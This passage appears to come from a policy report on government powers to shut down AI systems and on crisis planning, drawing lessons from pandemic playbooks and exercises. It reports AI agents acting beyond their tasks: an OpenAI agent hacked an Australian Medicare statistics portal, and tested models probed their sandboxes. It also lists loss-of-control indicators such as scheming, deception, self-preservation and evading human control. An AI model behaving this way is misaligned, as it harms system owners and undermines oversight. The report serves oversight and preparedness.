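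The bill might also not have covered one of the models involved, because it was unreleased and so had no customers or revenue. Even without the testing exclusion, DHS might have been able to order OpenAI to stop GPT-5.6 Sol but not the more advanced model working alongside it.

Some exclusion is justified because testers deliberately provoke sabotage and concealment to study them, and a developer would test less if provoking such behavior could lead to a federal order. A better rule would exempt what happens inside the test and end the exemption when the system reaches a computer outside it. Such an escape would usually be easy to establish, like the loss of a barrier at a nuclear plant. The coverage rule would also have to include models that a developer uses only internally.

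### What other proposals would change

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November from a panel of four experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under the recommendations, state officials could order an immediate emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut those systems down. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI.

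Letting the company act first makes sense because its engineers can usually stop a model fastest. But the condition assumes that the company knows about the danger and refuses to act. OpenAI refused no one in July; its staff had misunderstood what their agents were doing, and a state official who relied on them would probably have misunderstood it too.

It is also unclear how severe an emergency would have to be. California's existing law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft. These figures are five and ten times the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act. If the legislature used them for shutdowns, the state would have to foresee a much larger disaster than would trigger the federal power.

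House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act a day after Newsom's announcement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this wording would let officials act before an incident, so it could cover a jailbreak or an unreleased model that had begun to probe its sandbox. But someone would have to define "serious" and "immediate", and the sponsors were still asking experts to advise on the text.

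Industry has favoured a narrower power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), says that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted an industry-written draft bill in October that would have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm, and would have overridden some state laws. Such a strict condition prevents most false alarms, but the government may act too late.

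On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes his five principles for a law. Under these, regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the law would apply only to frontier companies. Bullock agrees with much of this but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it, and would like the company to be asked to support or oppose an actual bill.

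| Power or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | When officials could act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | When restricting or recalling a model is necessary and appropriate |
| US export controls | In force, with their use on models legally doubtful | When a model might reach foreign military intelligence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | After a covered incident |
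| California's recommendations | Awaiting a bill | When a company refuses to act in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Industry draft | Draft that Anthropic promoted in October | When catastrophic harm is imminent |
| Amodei's principles | Essay | When a model poses an unacceptable risk |

The federal and state proposals could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the House, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections. Lieu, Jacobs and Amodei all want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress set a maximum instead, federal law might override much of California's plan before the state had passed it.

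### Waiting before AI builds its successor

One of the five principles in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would slow AI development without requiring an official to spot an emergency. Once a company had a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

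The effect depends on how fast development already is. Suppose a developer needs G days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and then has to wait W days before the new model can help with the next. It can complete at most 365/(G + W) generations a year:

| Days to build a model (G) | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.5 a year | 1.4 a year |
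| 30 | 12.2 a year | 4.1 a year | 3.0 a year |
| 10 | 36.5 a year | 5.2 a year | 3.7 a year |

The wait therefore slows AI development more the faster it is moving. No matter how quickly AI systems learned to build their successors, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four generations a year. People could write this limit into law now without slowing present development much.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, still calls the proposed waits "too fast", and the table partly supports him. Even with a 60-day wait, a developer that went from 180 days per model to 30 would produce twice as many generations as before. The waits would also slow the developer less than the table shows, because it could keep using its older models in the meantime. And the formula counts generations without limiting how much more capable each one is.

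A company might also avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of which made it "much more capable". To prevent this, the law would have to measure progress from the last model that had completed a wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, since research that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful for building other models.

The wait starts automatically and also ends automatically unless the agency extends it. An agency with too few experts might therefore let a dangerous model through because it hadn't finished its tests. The company could instead have to show that the model was safe before the wait ended, as OpenAI's staff now have to show that an alert is false. A slow agency would then cause a delay, and developers would object that the delay might never end.

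Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei says this was not a response to an incident, and he describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Overreach and false security

The June controls gave critics of emergency powers a strong example. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, Rozenshtein notes. The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate ban, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new order. Outsiders had no way to tell whether officials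 had acted purely out of concern about cyberattacks.

The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as equipment with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This is a strong argument against trying to control copies of a model's weights, but a weaker one against shutting down a model that runs on its developer's servers. Those servers are a kind of chokepoint, as Anthropic showed by complying within hours.

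A shutdown order could create a false sense of security, however, if anyone can download the model. Anthropic found that models including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. An order to an American company would not stop Chinese models or copies on other people's computers. Even for a hosted model, DHS might not hear of an incident until 15 days after the company did.

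Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that regulating models one by one cannot work, Common Dreams reports, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They argue that companies would continue much as before, but with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to avoid such case-by-case judgements. Their bill, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. But someone would still have to decide which systems surpass human abilities, so a ban also faces a measurement problem.

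A law could limit overreach by requiring an independent finding of danger. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei supported a government power to block a model "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. But that centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it could hardly have served as an independent check. Because outside testing takes time, the law could let officials act first but have the order lapse unless an independent body confirmed the danger within, say, a week.

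Another limit would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that would work. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only a proportionate one, and a shutdown can be proportionate to a serious incident even if blocking one of the model's abilities would have been enough. Under the stricter rule, officials would have to explain why the milder steps on the bill's own list would fail. In June, they would have had to explain why a better classifier was not enough. Writing this explanation takes hours, which is acceptable for a jailbreak that has harmed nobody but not for an agent that is taking over machines. For urgent orders, the law could let officials act first and give their reasons a day or two later.

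Legislators could also make every order expire unless they ratify it. US experience with national emergencies shows why this default matters. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued because Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. If emergencies had expired unless Congress voted to extend them, Trump would have needed its support to continue the emergency.

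The same default could be dangerous for AI, because Congress is slow and may not vote even when most members support an order. A 30-day limit might still suit restrictions on a product that many people use. If an order is meant to contain an escaped agent, a judge could instead decide after 30 days whether the danger has passed.

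## Pandemic playbooks written before COVID-19

A legal power to shut down an AI system does little good if officials don't know when to use it or whom to consult first. A playbook is supposed to settle those questions beforehand. The US National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote one for pandemics. Diamond and Toosi (2020), in *Trump team failed to follow NSC’s pandemic playbook*, report that civil servants and political appointees wrote it because world leaders had mishandled their first response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

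### Questions, agencies and decisions

The National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016) has one part for outbreaks abroad and another for threats to the United States. The domestic part has these stages, followed by recovery:

| Stage | What starts it |
|---|---|
| 1a. Normal operations | No specific threat |
| 1b. Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere in the world, of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
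| 1c. Credible threat | Several confirmed cases anywhere, or a significant chance of a public health emergency |
| 2a. Initial response | Sustained spread between people anywhere, or the declaration of a public health emergency |
| 2b. Deployment | Rising US cases, a burden beyond a state's resources, or a state's request for help |
| 2c. Sustained response | Cases that keep climbing and disrupt essential services, or a presidential disaster declaration |

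At each stage, officials work through a list of questions and then a list of decisions, usually with the responsible agencies named beside them. At stage 1b they ask how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether local laboratories can detect it. They then plan for federal action and choose a credible spokesperson. At 1c they ask whether testing is keeping up with cases, look for funding and consider declaring an emergency. The decisions at 2a include buying protective equipment and preparing emergency approval for new tests and drugs.

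The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the domestic health response, while the FBI investigates whether somebody released the pathogen deliberately. USAID, the foreign aid agency, coordinates large responses abroad, with military support. Staff committees handle routine decisions, but harder ones, such as whether to screen travellers, can go to the president.

If officials decide against declaring a public health emergency at stage 1c, the playbook requires them to identify the triggers and thresholds that would change their minds. OpenAI's staff had no such rule on 27 June 2026, when they let the test run continue. If they had listed the conditions for stopping it, they might have included an outage of the package server, which happened a week later.

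But most of the playbook's triggers lead to a discussion rather than a fixed action. For example, officials ask whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if not, whether the national stockpile should release some. The NSC assumed that early in an outbreak "there will be more that is unknown than what is known", which is a good reason to leave room for judgement, although it also means that an administration could have followed the whole playbook and still decided too late.

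### What happened to the playbook in 2020

The main evidence that the Trump administration did not follow the playbook is Diamond and Toosi's Politico article of 25 March 2020. beSpacific's *Trump team failed to follow NSC’s pandemic playbook* quotes their finding that the administration lagged behind the playbook's timeline in detecting outbreaks, securing extra money and considering the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) adds that, under the playbook, the government should have begun gathering masks and gloves at least two months earlier.

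The playbook's text roughly supports that date. HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, which meets the condition for stage 2a, and the decisions listed for that stage include buying protective equipment. The playbook also clearly covered the new disease, because the NSC had named novel coronaviruses among the pathogens of concern.

According to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*, administration officials received a briefing on the playbook in 2017, and the president's homeland security adviser was enthusiastic about it. He lost his job in 2018, when the new national security adviser disbanded the NSC's pandemic directorate, which kept the playbook. These changes may be why nobody followed it, but Raw Story's *National Security Council gave Trump a 69-page pandemic plan three years ago* (2020) quotes Politico's caution that it was unclear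 whether officials had overlooked the playbook or deliberately taken another course.

KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020) reports that officials replied that the advice was dated and that they were relying on a strategy from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In May 2020 the White House press secretary said newer work had replaced the playbook, citing a 2018 pandemic plan and a large exercise in 2019.

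This account is partly right. The NSC meant its playbook to complement the government's operational plans, which had newer editions from January 2017 and January 2018. But the exercise had found a serious gap in both.

### Crimson Contagion, 2019

The Crimson Contagion exercise ran from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two smaller rehearsals and a seminar. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations among the participants. In the scenario, tourists catch a new H7N9 bird flu in China and carry it home, and doctors detect the first US case in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, with forecasts that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die.

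The newer plans put HHS in charge of the federal response but did not set out how the government would be organised under its leadership. HHS also had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them for the work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can do both in a declared disaster, but participants were unsure whether disaster law covered a pandemic. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately to buy vaccines and other supplies, and it would have to ask Congress for the money.

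Much of the confusion was about simpler things. HHS and FEMA used different information systems and both sent briefings to the White House, so it wasn't clear whose were official. States did not know how to request supplies or why the federal government had refused some requests. Participants were also unsure how to use the Defense Production Act, although the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines for a severe pandemic.

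HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration took little action on many of these lessons. That criticism is a little harsh for the August findings, since the covering letter of the HHS report is dated 9 December 2019, three weeks before China reported the new disease. But some of the problems predated the exercise. HHS had designed it because its responses to the 2009 flu, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA did not lead, and earlier exercises had produced the same confusion about disaster law.

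These gaps took time to close in the real emergency. The president signed Congress's first COVID-19 funding bill, worth $8.3 billion, on 6 March 2020, 66 days after China's report. FEMA took over coordinating the federal response later that month. A standing emergency fund and a settled chain of command would have been more useful than another plan.

### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

The UK had held a similar exercise three years before Crimson Contagion. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) reports that more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016, including staff from 13 government departments, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Most participants worked from their usual offices, by phone and email, instead of talking through a scenario as they would in a tabletop exercise. Ministers and officials met four times in a simulated crisis committee.

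The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but none had arrived. Public Health England concluded that the country's command structure was sound but that its preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

Nobody had an overview of the plans. The main strategy dated from 2011, and some of the organisations it referred to no longer existed. Other organisations had no written plans and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic, many of whom were leaving. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. The planners also had no evidence for their assumptions about how the public would react to measures such as mass burials.

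The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward", though this does not mean they were all completed. The clearest success was a draft pandemic influenza bill, which officials wrote after Cygnus showed that ministers would need to relax many statutory rules. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), the draft gave the government proposals it could quickly adapt. Parliament passed the resulting Coronavirus Act in March 2020, within a week of its introduction. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that officials also reviewed their dormant research contracts, including one for rapid telephone surveys of the public.

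Both of those steps were paperwork, whereas more capacity in social care would have required money and staff every year. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, found in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that health and social care were already running close to or beyond their limits before the pandemic. She also concluded that the country had failed to learn enough from its exercises.

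Secrecy probably made it harder to learn from Cygnus. A submission to ministers, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that four public bodies had so far refused every request for the exercise report. The government published it in the autumn of 2020, four years after the exercise. Until then, organisations that had not taken part could not check their own plans against it.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion also both left out the early decisions that might have kept the outbreak small. The exercises began about seven weeks into the outbreak, when the disease was already widespread, so participants practised only how to cope with a pandemic. If cases double every five days, they grow more than 600-fold in 47 days.

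### A strategy built around influenza

The UK's planners had made the same choice on a larger scale. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) compares the deaths that the government assumed in its worst-case scenarios for influenza and for any other new infectious disease:

| Year of the assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
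| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario involved 4,100 times as many deaths as the smaller scenario, which planners had based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. That outbreak never became a pandemic. Nobody had to plan for a disease as lethal as SARS that spread as easily as influenza. The risk assessments repeatedly claimed that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans belonging to two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

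The influenza scenario also left out the effect of countermeasures, because this is hard to predict for an unknown virus. That is a sensible way to estimate how bad a pandemic could get, but planners came to take the infections as given and concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, called this a failure of "doctrine". England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, agreed that the country had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it also needed a practical plan for when everything else had failed.

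Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She argued that governments can't plan for every possible event, so they should build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. She also said her unit lacked the capacity to work on several pandemic scenarios. The inquiry accepted that surprises happen and that influenza remains the greatest pandemic risk, but found that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

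Hammond's argument works only if the general capabilities include the ones a new disease requires. The UK had no system that it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected, because its influenza plan made little use of such a system. Hallett found that the 2011 strategy was "virtually abandoned on its first encounter with the pandemic". A few contrasting scenarios would have exposed the gap, even if none of them predicted the actual virus.

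### South Korea's emergency approval of tests

MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, when the country had too few tests. In response, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve an unlicensed diagnostic test during an outbreak if no adequate licensed test was available.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, health officials met representatives of more than 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked for a test and promised to approve a good one quickly. The first approval came eight days later, on 4 February, and a second company's test was approved on 12 February.

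Fast approval would have achieved little if Korea had not already been able to make and run the tests. It could not have built that capacity in eight days. From 7 February, about 50 hospitals and private laboratories joined the public laboratories that were already testing. They had the machines for genetic tests and specialist doctors to interpret the results, and Korean laboratory medicine specialists helped to check the new kits. Korean companies also knew how to manufacture such tests.

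The United States had a similar law and used it on the same day, 4 February, when its drug regulator, the FDA, gave emergency approval to a test from the CDC. But many of the kits the CDC sent out were faulty, and until 29 February other laboratories generally needed the FDA's approval before they could use their own tests. Both countries had the standing authority, but South Korea had arranged for many companies and laboratories to use it, while the US at first depended on a single test.

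South Korea had also rehearsed the start of an outbreak. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen specialists worked through a scenario in which a Korean family develops pneumonia after a trip to China, and discussed how to test for an unknown coronavirus. The choice of scenario was partly luck, but it was an obvious one after MERS. It is hard to say how much the law contributed to the country's low death toll in 2020, because South Korea also had strong powers to trace contacts and a public that remembered MERS.

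### The WHO declaration as a trigger

Governments share one trigger, WHO's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. WHO's director-general makes the declaration under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. The director-general decides whether an event qualifies after a committee of outside experts advises on the question.

A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, surveillance and medical care. They expire after three months unless WHO renews them, and governments don't have to follow them. Most binding duties apply whether or not there is a declaration. For example, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, and must give reasons if it restricts travel significantly more than WHO recommends.

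The declaration therefore triggers hardly any fixed action, unless a government or a fund has tied its own action to it, as the Pandemic Fund has. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. But many governments did little until after 11 March, 41 days later, when the director-general first called it a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning under the regulations.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which countries adopted in June 2024 and which took effect for most of them in September 2025, allow the director-general of the World Health Organization to declare a "pandemic emergency". The director-general can do so if a communicable disease has spread widely across countries, is overwhelming health systems and is causing substantial social and economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a stronger, coordinated international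 response. These criteria correct the fault in the 2009 flu alert, which depended on spread alone. Because they include high risk, the director-general can declare an emergency before the damage has happened.

The amendments also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They create a committee to help countries carry them out and a mechanism to coordinate funding. But declaring a pandemic emergency still does not oblige any government to close a border or start testing. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it.

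### Did preparedness scores predict outcomes?

In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, the UK second and South Korea ninth. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that neither countries' scores on this index nor their scores on a similar evaluation led by WHO correlated with how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died early in the pandemic.

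Such a comparison can mislead because rich countries tend to have both high scores and more older people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. Rich countries also count deaths more completely, so a poor country with a low score can look more successful than it was.

The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators tried to allow for these differences in a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. They still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust were the cause, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people might have prevented 40 percent. But the study was observational, and trust may partly reflect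 other things that help in an epidemic, such as competent administration.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different result. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. Some of the team had helped create the index, but their result deserves at least as much weight as the earlier ones because excess deaths are a better measure that largely avoids undercounting. The United States still did much worse than its first-place ranking would suggest.

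The scores probably measure something useful, but they are a poor guide to how a particular government will perform. An assessor can check that a country has a plan, laboratories and a law, but can't easily score whether its leaders will use them. Timed drills would give better evidence, for example by measuring how many days pass between a request for a new test and the first result from an ordinary hospital.

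## Government crisis plans for AI incidents

In a pandemic, everyone expects the health ministry to take part, even if its powers turn out to be unclear. AI incidents don't clearly belong to any one ministry. If an AI agent breaks into a government website, cybersecurity staff will deal with it, but they may not be responsible if a chatbot coaches somebody through making a biological weapon, because that involves no break-in.

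Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, use the weapons example in their Open Forum article *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. Australia's crisis framework assigns each kind of hazard to particular leaders. It defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, and weapons advice affects none of these. Grundy and Sadler argue that a model which evades its operator and copies itself doesn't fit the definition either. That example is weaker, because such a model would probably have to break into other people's computers to keep running, which would fit the definition. But they are right that a team assembled for a cyberattack may lack people who understand the model or know whether its developer can roll it back.

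A plan has to settle who hears about an incident first, who judges how serious it is and who then leads. It should also specify who may contact the developer and the cloud companies that run the model, and who will speak to the public and other governments. Australian officials had to work out several of these answers as they went along in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

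### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

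Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November:

| Date (2026) | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
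| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (a digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister announces it |

OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government was formally told. The company evidently had better ways to reach the government.

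Each step the government took was reasonable for an ordinary software flaw. Staff checked that the flaw was real, rated its impact as low, repaired what they could and told their managers. The agency's security chief later explained that he had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute because staff had first worked on verifying and mitigating the flaw. A minister's representative suggested contacting the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

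The low rating was fair as a measure of damage, but Marles pointed out that this was the first time an AI agent was known to have gained unauthorized access to the Australian government's systems. According to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, a week after staff had rated the incident. A second rating, for how far the AI system had departed from its instructions, would have given staff a reason to call the AI Safety Institute at once.

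Nobody was solely responsible for talking to OpenAI. The Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team and arranged the briefing with its security staff in San Francisco, while Services Australia held its own discussions with the company. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

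The delays probably did little harm, because the agent had finished its task months before and the data were not very sensitive. They would have mattered more if someone else had found the same flaw. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a vulnerability after it was detected, and now take about 10 hours. The portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email.

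### RAND's design for a loss-of-control emergency

The Medicare agent did something nobody had asked for, but OpenAI could still switch it off. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for RAND, plan for a worse case, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They divide the work into three stages and look for gaps in each:

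| Stage | Gaps | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs; few outside checks on developers' tests | Governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection; governments also keep track of computing resources |
| Escalation | Companies' safety frameworks differ, and no clear threshold exists for starting an emergency response | Developers write and practise escalation protocols; governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers |
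| Containment | Firewalls and other ordinary defences may be insufficient, especially if the system has already gained control of significant resources | Developers prepare rapid and flexible measures; governments help to secure model weights |

The missing escalation threshold seems the most serious of these gaps, because without one, staff can detect an incident and still fail to escalate it. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test run continue, and Services Australia spent four days on the breach before it told anyone outside the agency. In both cases, people had the information but no rule for when to involve others.

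A government also needs someone to receive reports that a threshold has been crossed. Somani and colleagues address their main recommendations to governments and developers in general, so each country would still have to specify whom to contact and how. Wasil and colleagues, writing about the United States in 2024, more specifically proposed at least one government hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies, and a dedicated unit to coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers. Hotline staff with that training would probably have recognized that OpenAI's message was more than a routine tip-off.

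Neither design deals easily with models that anyone can download. A government can ask a developer to report what its own systems do, but Somani and colleagues note that people can run and modify open models with little oversight. The first sign of an incident may then come from a victim who does not know that an AI system was involved.

### How indicators become warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has tried to fill the gap in warning signs with a method from the intelligence services. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour that could signal a loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Analysts choose the indicators in advance, collect indications, and raise the warning level as the indications become more frequent and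 serious.

The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get round human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
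- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment with what its developers intended

IST had found indications of all seven by February 2026, some in experiments and some in ordinary use. Whether a behaviour has ever occurred is therefore no longer a useful trigger, and the warning levels depend mostly on where it occurs and how often:

| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
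| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

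The OpenAI breaches are hard to place on this scale. The models were unreleased or under test, which suggests Level 1, but Hugging Face and Services Australia were victims, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing creates a similar problem. A government that adopted the scale would do better to classify an incident by where its effects were felt than by why the developer was running the model.

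A warning level describes the overall state of the technology, so it can't replace a severity rating for a single event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a rating. It grades loss of control as Deviation, Bounded or Strict, based on severity and persistence. Persistence is useful to include because an agent that is still active needs an immediate response, while one that has already stopped needs an investigation. The Medicare breach would presumably count as a Deviation.

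IST's levels also have no fixed actions attached. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues hope that organisations will use them to agree on responses before the situation worsens, and IST plans to publish mitigation strategies later. Until somebody attaches duties to each level, a move from 2 to 3 would, much like a WHO declaration, oblige hardly anyone to act. A government could begin with inexpensive duties. At Level 2, for example, it might check its contact list with every frontier developer, and at Level 3 staff the hotline day and night.

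### China's national plan

China has gone furthest in including AI in its emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines for providers of generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

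The guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the phases and suggest what each could include for AI:

| Phase | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds; direct channels between developers and officials |
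| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; watching data centres for models that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restricting access to the model, including inside the company; reporting to regulators or the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for failures without assigning blame; updated plans |

Zhang and colleagues note that China's current rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. An AI service provider has to pass an assessment covering 31 risks before it offers a model to the public. The researchers would add tests for catastrophic risks to that assessment and require each company to keep a written policy like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. To release a model, a company would in effect have to make if-then commitments in this policy, naming several dangerous capabilities beyond those of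 its present model and the safeguards it would add if a model reached each one.

A legal requirement would probably achieve more than another request for voluntary commitments. Three Chinese companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that none has done so. Five of the other 17 signatories had not either. But a check before public release would miss a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that such policies mainly serve the first two phases and may not help against dangers that nobody foresaw.

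Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. This is only loosely true, because the national plan treats AI as one item on a list and the detailed guidelines are for companies. Early in 2026, Chinese regulators acted quickly when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through companies and local governments. They restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete emails and core production data. The quick response is encouraging, but regulators were instructing bodies that the state already controls, and the program had not escaped from anyone.

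### The United States, Europe and Australia

The US government published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), praises the plan as a foundation but calls it a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open who would have the authority to do what. CNAS wants officials to prepare contingency plans for particular AI scenarios and to involve AI companies in revising the government's cyber incident playbooks. It also wants a formal review after each incident.

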